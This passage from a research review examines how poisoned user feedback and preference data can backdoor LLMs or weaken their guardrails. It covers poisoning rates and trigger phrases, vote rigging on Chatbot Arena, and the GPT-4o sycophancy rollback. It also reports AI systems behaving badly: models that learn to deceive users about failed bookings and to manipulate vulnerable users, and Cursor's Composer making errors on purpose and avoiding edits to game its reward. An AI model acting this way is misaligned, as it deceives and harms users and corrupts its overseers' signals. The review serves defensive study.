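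Passing the backdoor on to the chatbot was much harder and required poisoning about 5% of the data. The annotator controls only the comparisons that train the reward model. In the next stage, the chatbot writes its own answers, and the reward model can reward a harmful one only if the chatbot produces it. Hillel and colleagues' user faced the same obstacle. Rando and Tramèr thought 5% was probably impractical, although 3% was enough when the attacker targeted a single topic. They assumed that the developer did not check the annotators' work and used the same prompts in both stages.

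Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, repeated the attack on the same data with DPO, which has no separate reward model to get past. They had GPT-4 rate how harmful the answers were from 1 to 5. Corrupting a random 4% of the data gave an average score of 3.43 after five passes through the training set, while corrupting a random 0.5% gave 2.26. When the attacker instead picked the comparisons that would influence the model most, corrupting 0.5% gave 3.42.

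The much-quoted 0.5% therefore applies to an attacker with inside access. To pick those comparisons, he has to train a clean copy of the model on the full dataset and use it to score every example. An outsider who used a downloadable model instead might pick the wrong ones, because the most influential examples differed from model to model. Llama's had almost no overlap with those of the other two models tested, which shared only 22% of theirs with each other. The advantage also took time to appear. After two passes, the chosen 0.5% scored 2.09, barely above the 1.99 for a random 0.5%.

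A secret word also makes the attack easier, because the model only has to learn one exception. When Pathmanathan and colleagues tried to make a model more harmful for everybody, without a secret word, they had to corrupt far more of the data. Corrupting 25% of the comparisons, chosen with inside access, had about the same effect as corrupting a random 50%.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, also found an effect that did not need a trigger. Their attack, RankPoison, aimed to make answers longer, which costs money because many companies charge by length. The attacker could only change which of two answers ranked higher. With 5% of the rankings reversed, the model wrote a longer answer than the clean model in 73% of cases, and the average length rose by about a third.

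RankPoison avoided reversals that would noticeably damage safety, since a developer would be more likely to spot such damage. The rate of harmful answers still rose from 7.4% to 9.9%. A cruder version, which randomly reversed rankings where people had preferred the shorter answer, raised it to 13.7%. Corrupting 5% of the labels therefore nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers for every user, even though the attacker had a different goal. This result is compatible with Pathmanathan and colleagues' much higher figures, because the two teams used different data, training methods and measures of harm. It also suggests that an attacker needs less corrupted data to weaken the guardrails than to remove them.

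In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested how much the effect of misleading feedback depends on the model. They trained 22 models with DPO after corrupting 3% of the data so that a trigger phrase would make the model mention a particular brand, politician or political topic. On average across these targets, the attack raised mentions by less than 1 percentage point in one model and by 82 points in another. Larger models tended to be more vulnerable in the Qwen-2.5 family but less vulnerable in the Yi-1.5 family. A result from one 7-billion-parameter model is therefore a poor guide to how another would behave, let alone a much larger commercial one.

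Fu and colleagues also used a trigger to make Llama-2-7B less harmless. The attack lowered the model's harmlessness score by 16 to 23 points under all five versions of preference tuning they tried. They also found that a backdoor can spread beyond its original trigger. When they linked bad answers to prompts that gave the year as 2024 or 2025, the models also gave worse answers when the year was 2026 or 2027.

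The paper concludes from its measurements that even a tiny amount of poison can change a model dramatically. Its own formula points the other way. For mentions of Tesla by Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the researchers fitted

$$\log f = 93.94\,r - 7.22,$$

where $f$ is how often the model mentions the company and $r$ is the corrupted share of the data. With no corruption, this gives mentions in 0.07% of answers. Corrupting 0.1% of the data raises the figure only to 0.08%, while corrupting 3% raises it to 1.2% and 5% to 8%. The effect grows quickly at higher shares but is close to nothing at the low ones that an outsider could most easily reach.

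Paid annotators could more plausibly control these percentages of the data than users could. If 400 contractors supplied equal shares of a company's comparisons, 20 would have to cooperate to control 5%. Two could control 0.5%, although they would normally lack the inside access needed to choose the most damaging examples.

### Newer attacks on preference data

More recent studies look more closely at what the attacker can do. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) considers an attacker who can reverse labels in an existing dataset but cannot add conversations to it. This attacker is more like a dishonest contractor than a dishonest user, who also decides what the conversation is about. According to the paper, such attacks are harder to plan than attacks on systems with numerical rewards, because a choice between two answers affects the finished model less directly.

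Other work has lowered the number of labels a well-informed attacker needs. *SAFER* (2025) cites an attack that succeeded by reversing only 0.3% of labels, and makes small, targeted changes of its own to expose weaknesses in reward models that judge safety. An attacker who has to invent new comparisons may face a harder task. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, by Nika, Nöther and colleagues, analyses how many invented comparisons it takes to impose a chosen behaviour. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), which is mainly about defences, cites their proof that the number may be large.

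Developers can also use training methods that are less open to such attacks. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when a fixed rule scores the answers, an attacker has no preference labels to corrupt. This offers little protection for guardrails, because a program that can check a sum can't check whether a chatbot should have answered Maria. Training on refusals will probably continue to depend on human judgement or on models that imitate it.

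### Does the number of bad examples matter more than their share?

The percentages above become harder to reach as a service grows. An attacker who needs 1% of the feedback must supply 100 examples in a pool of 10,000 but 100,000 in a pool of ten million. If the attacker instead needs a fixed number, such as 250, the size of the service does not protect it.

The best evidence for a fixed number comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. They hid 100, 250 or 500 documents in that text to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although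 the largest had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of bad examples, and mixing them with 100,000 clean ones instead of 1,000 made little difference. Tests on GPT-3.5, trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, gave similar results.

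In both experiments, the attacker wrote the text that the model learned to imitate, which chatbot users cannot do. Neither experiment used ratings or preference tuning.

Hillel and colleagues come closest to testing the claim on user feedback. When they mixed 100 malicious ratings about financial news with 10,000 ordinary examples, the model chose the false story 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any malicious ratings. They concluded that the number of bad examples matters most. But this was a multiple-choice test, and the false stories mostly disappeared when the model answered freely. In a preliminary test, false stories appeared in 16% of open answers, but that test used both a large number and a large share of malicious examples, so it doesn't help settle which matters more.

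Rando and Tramèr concluded the opposite, that the share of corrupted data matters more than the number of corrupted examples. Two rounds of training on data with 3% corruption showed a chatbot more corrupted examples in total than one round with 5% would, but produced a weaker backdoor. However, seeing the same example twice may teach a model less than seeing two different ones, and the second round also repeated the clean examples. A direct test would keep the corrupted examples fixed and add clean ones, as Souly and colleagues did. PoisonBench doesn't settle the question either, because Fu and colleagues increased the share and number of corrupted examples together.

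A likely explanation for much of the disagreement is that clean data protects a model only if it contradicts the attack. Suppose an attacker submits 250 thumbs-ups for the claim that a potassium level of 5.9 is harmless. In a pool of 100,000 honest ratings, perhaps 50 concern that question, so the attacker's ratings outnumber them five to one. In a pool of a million, about 500 do, and they outnumber the attacker's two to one. But if the attack depends on a secret word that nobody else types, no honest rating contradicts it in either pool, and 250 examples may work equally well in both.

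This would explain why a fixed number of poisoned examples was enough for Souly and colleagues, whose clean examples did not contain the trigger. It also fits Hillel and colleagues' result, since a general research dataset is unlikely to contain much about their invented news stories. They similarly suggest that the clean feedback pushed the model in unrelated directions and so could not cancel the attack. No experiment has tested this by adding honest ratings on the attacker's own topic.

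If the explanation is right, common questions are safer than rare ones. Many people ask whether they can take two painkillers together, so honest ratings of that answer would probably far outnumber misleading ones. They would probably not do so for a question about potassium three weeks after a transplant, which few people ask. Honest feedback that supports refusals would work against a general attempt to make a model refuse less, but Han and colleagues' work on the Love reaction suggests that users seldom reward a model for refusing.

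### What a fixed number would require at a large company

A few hundred misleading ratings could change a commercial chatbot only if they reached the training set. Suppose a company collects ten million rated conversations and trains on a random 100,000 of them. If an attacker submitted 1,000, only about ten would be in the sample, and if the company's pool doubled, only about five would. So when a company samples a fixed amount of data, the attacker's share of the pool matters, even if the effect of training depends only on the number of bad examples. To get 250 conversations into the sample from the original pool, the attacker would have to submit about 25,000, probably through fake (Sybil) accounts, and the conversations would have to differ enough not to be removed as near-duplicates.

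Some ways of choosing data help the attacker, such as Han and colleagues' method of over-representing Love reactions. If 0.1% of a service's 100 million messages receive a Love, 1,000 false Loves would affect 0.001% of messages but make up about 1% of Loves.

The ratings would also have to influence the chatbot fairly directly. If they only train a reward model, as the Love reactions did, small amounts of poisoned data may have little effect on the chatbot, a problem Rando and Tramèr found. A company that ran KTO on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would come much closer to the conditions in Hillel and colleagues' experiments.

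Any change caused by misleading feedback would have to survive further training. Souly and colleagues kept training some of their poisoned models on clean text and found that the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had introduced it. They did not test whether it would survive a commercial model's full safety training. An attacker seeking a lasting effect might have to keep submitting feedback for each new version, which would give the company more chances to notice the pattern or filter it out.

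Finally, the attacker can reward a harmful answer only if the model produces one. If a safety classifier blocks the request before the model responds, the attacker can only give the refusal a thumbs-down, which was the weakest kind of feedback in the invented KTO example. But this feedback needs no special prompts, and it looks exactly like a complaint from an honest user whom the filter blocked by mistake. None of these experiments measured what would happen if thousands of Sybil accounts gave it at once.

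## Records from systems already in use

Spammers have tried something similar on Gmail. Users can mark a message in their spam folder as "not spam", and Google learns from these reports. A false report is much like a false complaint about a chatbot's refusal, because the person who submits it wants a filter to let more through.

### Attacks on spam filters, chatbots and rankings

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account of Google's work against abuse, reports that the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". There were at least four large attempts to shift Gmail's filter this way between late November 2017 and early 2018. This is good first-hand evidence that people attack feedback loops in practice, but Bursztein does not say how far any attempt shifted the filter. Gmail also combines several classifiers with a system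 that tracks senders' reputations, so misleading one classifier would not necessarily get spam delivered.

Spammers have a stronger motive than most people who might attack a chatbot, because they earn money from the emails that get through. They can also check whether an attack worked by emailing their own account. Someone who submits misleading ratings to a chatbot may wait months for the next version and never learn whether the company trained on those ratings.

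People also use false feedback to get legitimate material blocked or demoted. In 2017, 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the score of CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores. Bursztein warned that attackers would eventually turn any feedback mechanism against innocent users. On a chatbot, a group could report harmless answers about a subject it dislikes until the developer's filter starts blocking them. People like Maria would then no longer get those answers, and the developer might believe it had made the product safer.

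The best-known attack on a chatbot targeted Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 to imitate a young American woman. Within hours it was posting racist and political messages. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Tay at first repeated what people wrote to it, which a program can do without learning anything. It later produced offensive posts of its own, which suggests that users' messages did affect what it wrote to others, but Microsoft's statement does not explain how. Tay is good evidence that users will organise against a chatbot within hours, but weak evidence about ratings, which played no reported part.

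Researchers have studied false votes more closely on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores using the same formula as a reward model. Votes directly change only the ranking, but researchers also train reward models on votes that such sites publish, so false votes could eventually influence a chatbot.

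An attacker who wants to rig the ranking first has to work out which model wrote which answer. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, did this with more than 95% accuracy for most models, using a simple program that looked at the words in each answer. In their simulation, an attacker could then lift a Gemini model from second place to first with 696 votes. But the site picks models at random, so the attacker would need to submit about 45,000 prompts to come across the right model often enough.

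Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can avoid most of the wait for a favoured model to appear. Chatbot Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also help the favourite. For example, if the favourite is tenth, the attacker can vote against the ninth whenever it appears. The researchers added invented votes to about 1.7 million real ones from the site's records and found that a few hundred could improve a model's rank.

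Only one of these studies interacted with the live site. On 13 October 2024, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) used a program to send 100 queries to Chatbot Arena and vote on the answers, as reported in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*. The program got past the site's two systems for detecting bots. The researchers had it vote only for ties to avoid distorting the ranking.

| Study | Result in simulation | Votes on the live site |
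|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 696 votes lift a model from second place to first | None |
| Min and colleagues | A few hundred votes improve a model's rank | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | False votes in 10% of the data lift a model from 36th place to 29th | Automated "tie" votes |

The live test shows that automated votes could get in, but not that they could have changed the real ranking. Careless voters may be as much of a problem as dishonest ones. When Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the votes in their data with random ones, two of the three models they followed moved five places.

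Model developers are probably the people best placed to rig the ranking. In the live test, about 20% of the answers came from a family of models that its developer released two days later, apparently because the site shows new models more often. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that Chatbot Arena tells developers when it starts testing their model and under what alias. A dishonest developer would therefore know when to vote and what to look for.

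Chatbot Arena's operators told Huang and colleagues that they knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. But the site had let one program vote, so they may have missed others.

### No confirmed case in a large chatbot

No public record confirms that users have poisoned the safety training of a large commercial chatbot. The evidence that they could do so comes from laboratory studies such as Hillel and colleagues' work on small models.

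Poisoning of user feedback may not have happened in systems already in use. Someone who wants a forbidden answer can try to trick the current model, which is known as jailbreaking, and may have the answer within minutes. This takes much less effort than submitting thousands of ratings in the hope of changing a future version. Poisoning makes sense mainly for someone who wants to change what other people see. Companies may also give raw ratings too little weight for an attack to work.

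But an attack could have gone unnoticed. A new version of a chatbot differs from the old one in many ways, so if it refuses less often, staff have several possible explanations. A change confined to one rare subject might never come up in their tests. Detaching feedback from accounts also makes it harder to see that a thousand complaints came from one group. A company that discovered an attack would have reasons to keep quiet, since an announcement could embarrass it and encourage imitators.

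The lack of reported attacks is therefore only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. It is somewhat better evidence that none has caused a large and obvious change in a popular chatbot, because many users would have noticed, as they quickly did when honest feedback caused such a change.

### How OpenAI's sycophantic update happened

OpenAI finished releasing its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, on a Friday and had begun to undo it by Sunday. The model flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, which can be dangerous for users in poor mental health.

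The update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, newer training data, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example, a user describes a bad business plan, and the chatbot can answer frankly or with flattery. The main reward gives the frank answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.4, while the reward based on users' ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9.

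| Weight of main reward / user ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Training favours the frank answer under the first set of weights and flattery under the second, even though every user has rated honestly and nobody's opinion has changed.

OpenAI has not shown how much of the change in GPT‑4o came from user ratings. It called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, but also described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of how it shapes its models. How much weight OpenAI gave the ratings, and how they combined with the other changes, therefore probably mattered more than its use of them.

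The tests missed the problem partly because they used the same kind of evidence as the training. In the A/B test, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between answers, and how much people used the model. Training had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings, so it was likely to score well on them whether or not its answers had become better for people.

The OpenAI safety tests that could stop a release focused on malicious users who wanted help causing harm, whereas here the model's sycophancy was harming the users themselves. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover it, and some of the expert testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

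The company promised several changes:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as possible reasons to stop a release, even if the only evidence was the judgement of testers.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before everyone else.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.
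- It would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when collecting and using feedback.

The last change is probably the hardest to make. A user can click thumbs-up within seconds of reading an answer but may need weeks to find out that the advice was bad, and by then has little reason to go back and change the rating.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

The update changed how ChatGPT treated people in general, which helped users notice it. A model that behaved badly only towards a few people would be harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in a simulation that training on user feedback can produce such a model.

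They started with Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. They trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations with KTO, let the new version talk to more simulated users, and repeated the process. The conversations covered four situations:

- A user with a harmful habit, such as drug use, wanted the chatbot's encouragement.
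- A user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it.
- A user was unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- A user asked a political question that revealed their own opinion.

Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, leave out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and agree with extreme political views. It learned these behaviours, which nobody had tried to teach it, because the simulated users gave such answers better ratings.

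The researchers then changed the first situation so that only 2% of users still rewarded encouragement of a harmful habit. The background information given to the model hinted that these users were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise the hints, and it encouraged the habit in the vulnerable users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

This result fits the explanation suggested above for why a few poisoned examples can be enough. The model learns from independent users' ratings how to treat those users, but these ratings do little to counteract what it learns about gullible ones. The description of a vulnerable person works like a backdoor trigger, although no attacker planted it.

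Ordinary tests can miss manipulation that targets vulnerable users. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 1,000 conversations includes about 20 with them, and the other 980 look normal. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity contain no hints that a user is vulnerable. The manipulative models often scored about the same on these tests as before training, and some scored better.

Two attempts to prevent the behaviour had limited success. Adding examples of safe answers to the training data improved the models' scores on safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better in some cases. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

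Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad answers, so the simulation shows what training can do with such feedback but doesn't measure how common it is. They also concede that one of the four situations was unrealistic. Real people in a crisis may not rate answers at all, and a chatbot would usually have to infer that someone was vulnerable from subtler evidence. But a chatbot that remembers past conversations could have plenty of that evidence. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

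### Training on live signals

Live products have shown milder forms of the same behaviour. Han and colleagues randomly gave Meta's users either an ordinary chatbot or one of two versions they had trained, to different degrees, to earn Love reactions. The more weight the reaction had in training, the more often users sent it. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. The most heavily trained version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people often send a heart when they say goodbye.

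This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher score in a way its developer did not intend. Unlike feedback poisoning, it can happen even when all users are honest.

Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant, trains its Composer model on users' live behaviour. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Cursor releases a version, converts users' responses into rewards, retrains the model, tests it and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions in a day.

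The signals are mostly implicit. For example, Cursor measures whether users keep the code that Composer wrote and whether their next message expresses dissatisfaction. In an A/B test, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but they come from people doing real work, and a company that can repeat the process several times a day could accumulate many of them.

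Composer also found two ways to cheat:

- Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had used a tool incorrectly, such as by sending an invalid command. Composer learned to make such errors deliberately on tasks that it was likely to fail, because it then avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting the errors as failures.
- Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through its monitoring and changed the reward.

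The second case resembles an unnecessary refusal. If a developer penalises bad answers but not missing ones, a model can improve its score by answering less.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating more likely but also easier to discover, because real users complain when the model fails to do their work. This argument is reasonable for code, since programmers usually find out whether a program runs, but much less convincing for advice or companionship. Users often liked GPT-4o's flattery, at least at first, and people don't report a fault in answers they like.

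A five-hour cycle also leaves little time for the kind of hands-on testing that raised doubts about GPT-4o. It could help attackers, who would see the effect of false signals the same day, as spammers can. Cursor's account covers how well Composer writes code, not what it refuses, and does not discuss dishonest users.

### What praise and complaints refer to

Liu and colleagues studied two sets of logs that show how much the meaning of feedback depends on its source. One set came from Chatbot Arena, where many people were trying out models. The other, WildChat, came from people who used a free chatbot for everyday tasks and shared their conversations in return.

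Praise was rare in both the everyday-use logs and the Chatbot Arena logs, while complaints and requests for correction were common, especially later in a conversation. In the everyday-use logs, requests that led to praise were on average clearer and more demanding than others, which suggests that people were thanking the model for doing something difficult. In the Chatbot Arena logs, requests that led to praise had the lowest average quality. Many came from people who were jailbreaking the model and praised it to encourage it to go further.

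Those people were probably trying to influence the rest of their own conversation, not a future version of the model. But if a developer collected their praise as implicit feedback, training on it would reward the model for breaking its safety rules. This may be the closest that public chatbot logs come to feedback poisoning, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

An automatic measure of toxicity gave a similar result. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 user messages that led to praise with 1,000 random ones from each set of logs. In both sets, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic. A difference this small would not make praise useless as a signal, but it could work against a developer who wants to maintain a model's refusals.

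The researchers also tested whether the feedback improved models. They used KTO to train two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on answers that had drawn praise or complaints. Vicuna's score on simple questions barely changed, but its score on harder questions fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on the Chatbot Arena logs and to 24.3 after training on WildChat. Mistral started with much lower scores and improved, though sometimes only slightly. GPT-4o-mini's mistakes in identifying the feedback may explain part of this result.

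Complaints were also an unreliable guide to which answers needed fixing. The researchers replaced answers with better ones from GPT-4o-mini and trained on those. Choosing the answers that users had complained about did not consistently help, and on the harder questions, choosing conversations at random worked better every time.

### Approval of conversations that may harm the user

A company can also study whether people approve of answers that are bad for them. At Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who's in Charge?* by looking for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that Claude might leave users with false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or lead them to act against their own values. In some, Claude confirmed users' elaborate theories about being persecuted. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send word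 for word.

Even the most common severe problem, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million ordinary conversations that the researchers analysed with Clio. To examine approval and changes over time, they used a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. They chose rated conversations because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones. This longer storage creates a privacy risk for Maria, but it also made this safety research possible.

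Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average rated conversation. This was true for all three kinds of risk, and the patterns were consistent across subjects such as relationships and health.

When the conversation contained signs that harm had already occurred, approval depended on the type of harm. If users appeared to have adopted a false belief, approval was still above average, presumably because they did not know the belief was false. If they had acted on Claude's advice or moral judgements in a way that conflicted with their own values, approval was well below average. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. Ratings can therefore reveal harm that users recognise during the conversation, but may reward harm they miss.

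The study's results suggest that most users were not put off by the harmful answers, which alone is a problem for a developer who trains on raw ratings. They do not show that people preferred the harmful parts. Anthropic's ratings apply to a whole conversation, so someone might click thumbs-up because Claude was patient and kind, despite its bad advice. The researchers also could not see how the same person would have rated a more careful answer.

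Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited a disempowering reply, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each, and let the reward model choose among them. Giving it more replies to choose from neither greatly increased nor reduced the share of disempowering replies it chose. A reward model trained on more than users' clicks can thus avoid making the problem much worse, but this one did not correct it.

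The share of rated conversations with these risks rose during 2025, with a sharp increase around June. New Claude models came out around then, but the increase continued for months, so they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The people giving feedback may also have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users click thumbs-down because of a failed task. Emotional conversations then make up a larger share of the feedback, even if they are no more common.

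### Who gives feedback and who cannot

People choose whether to rate an answer, so those who do may differ from those who don't. This self-selection can mislead a developer even when every complaint is sincere.

Suppose a safety classifier blocks 1,000 requests, of which 900 are harmful and 100 are harmless questions like Maria's. People with harmless questions are twice as likely to complain, because they feel the chatbot treated them unfairly.

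| Blocked requests | Number | Share who complain | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 10% | 90 |
| Harmless | 100 | 20% | 20 |

Of the 110 complaints, 90 (about 82%) concern harmful requests. If the developer treated every complaint as evidence of a mistake and retrained the classifier accordingly, it would be training the classifier to let harmful requests through in those 90 cases. Maria's complaint would be one of the 20 that deserved attention, and another 80 people with harmless questions would have left without complaining.

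If the classifier is much too strict, perhaps only 100 of the 1,000 blocked requests are harmful. At the same complaint rates as before, harmful requests would lead to 10 complaints and harmless ones to 180, so the harmful share of complaints would fall from 82% to about 5%. A developer therefore cannot interpret the complaints without already knowing roughly how often the classifier is wrong, which is what it hoped to learn from them. Staff can estimate this error rate by checking a random sample of blocked requests, including those that nobody complained about.

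Real complaint rates for harmful and harmless requests are not public, and they may differ from these. Someone who has asked for help with a crime may avoid complaining so as not to draw attention to it, which would make complaints more trustworthy. But someone determined to get around the filter might complain every time.

Some people affected by an answer cannot give feedback on it. In Anthropic's study, users asked Claude to judge their partners, and Claude called some of those partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story. The users could click thumbs-up, but their partners did not know about the conversations. Similarly, if a chatbot helps someone write a convincing scam, the scammer may rate the answer highly, but the victim cannot rate it. Refusals often exist to protect such people, so even complete and honest feedback from users would undervalue refusals.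 A developer has to account for these people's interests in another way, such as written rules or a separate safety score like the one Han and colleagues used.

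## Mathematical limits on private and manipulation-resistant feedback

A company may want to know how many users find a guardrail too strict without learning any individual's opinion or letting a few dishonest users distort the result. Researchers have proved limits on how well any method can do this. Unlike experiments, proofs cover attacks that nobody has tried yet, but they apply only to systems that meet their assumptions, and many feedback loops do not.

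### The definition of differential privacy

Let $M$ be a procedure that turns a set of records into a result, such as a count or a trained model, with some randomness along the way. It is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results $S$,

$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S].$$

Changing Maria's record therefore can't make any result more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely. That factor is 1.1 when epsilon is 0.1, 2.7 when it is 1, and 148 when it is 5. When epsilon is 25, one of the settings in the attack on Urania, the factor is about 72 billion, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

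Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 10% chance that Maria complained about a refusal. After seeing the published result, the neighbour could reasonably raise that to at most 11% if epsilon is 0.1, 23% if it is 1, and 94% if it is 5. These limits hold even if the neighbour knows everyone else's answer. Many practical methods satisfy a looser version of the definition, which adds a small number $\delta$ to the right-hand side.

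In the central version of differential privacy, the company collects everyone's true answers and adds noise to what it publishes. Users have to trust the company with their answers, which a thief or a court could still obtain. In the local version, each user's device adds noise to the answer before sending it, so the company never holds the true answers. The inequality then requires that no message be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely under one true answer as under another. Google and Apple have both used local methods to collect statistics from users' devices, as Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) note in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*.

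### Randomised response with dishonest users

The oldest local method is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. Each device sends the true answer with probability

$$p=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and the opposite answer otherwise. At an epsilon of 1, $p$ is 73.1%. At 0.1 it is 52.5%, so a single message reveals little more than a coin toss would.

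Say that a company asks 10,000 users whether a guardrail is too strict, and that 30% of honest users think it is. The expected share of "yes" messages from honest users is

$$q=0.3p+0.7(1-p)=(1-p)+0.3(2p-1).$$

At an epsilon of 1, this is 40.8%. The company knows $p$, so it can undo the effect of the noise by subtracting $1-p$ and dividing by $2p-1$:

$$\frac{0.4076-0.2689}{0.4621}=0.30.$$

Dividing by $2p-1$ is the same as multiplying by a correction factor of $1/(2p-1)$, which is 2.16 at an epsilon of 1 and 20 at 0.1. The correction recovers the right answer on average, but it also magnifies any other change in the share of "yes" messages.

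Now let 1% of the users be attackers whose devices skip the randomisation and always send "yes". The share of "yes" messages rises from $q$ to $0.99q+0.01$, an increase of $0.01(1-q)$. After the correction, the estimate has moved by

$$\frac{0.01(1-q)}{2p-1}.$$

| | Plain counting | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction factor | 1 | 2.16 | 20.0 |
| Shift caused by attackers | 0.7 points | 1.3 points | 10.2 points |
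| Random error with 10,000 users | 0.5 points | 1.1 points | 10 points |
| Random error with a million users | 0.05 points | 0.1 points | 1 point |

The random error here is the standard deviation of the estimate, $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}\,/(2p-1)$ for $n$ users. A hundred times as many users makes this error ten times smaller, but the shift caused by attackers stays the same as long as they remain 1% of the total.

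With 10,000 users and an epsilon of 0.1, the estimate is typically off by 10 points even without attackers, so it is useless either way. With a million users, the company would get an estimate of about 40%, give or take a point, when the figure without the attackers would be 30%, so the extra feedback makes a wrong estimate look reliable.

The larger shifts come from attackers controlling the message their devices send, which requires a modified app or a script that imitates one. If they had only pretended to find the guardrail too strict and let their devices randomise that answer, the shift would have been 0.7 points at every epsilon. After the correction, each "yes" message counts as $p/(2p-1)$ votes, which is 1.6 votes at an epsilon of 1 and 10.5 at 0.1, and each "no" message counts as a negative number of votes. An honest user's message counts on average as one vote if their true answer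 is "yes" and none if it is "no", but an attacker sends "yes" every time.

### Why a better local method would not help

Cheu and colleagues proved that this weakness does not belong to randomised response alone. For yes-or-no answers from $n$ users, $m$ of them attackers, every locally private method has a worst-case error of at least roughly

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon\sqrt n}+\frac{m}{\varepsilon n}.$$

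The proof compares two situations. In one, honest users are evenly split and attackers are present. In the other, there are no attackers, but more users genuinely say "yes". The messages look so similar in both that no analysis can reliably tell the two situations apart.

The theorem assumes that users send their messages without back-and-forth with the company, and that the company doesn't know who the attackers are. The detailed version also requires at least 931 users, of whom at most one in eight are attackers. A rating button on a popular chatbot could easily meet these conditions. The theorem doesn't apply if the company can recognise and remove Sybil accounts, so checking accounts can still help.

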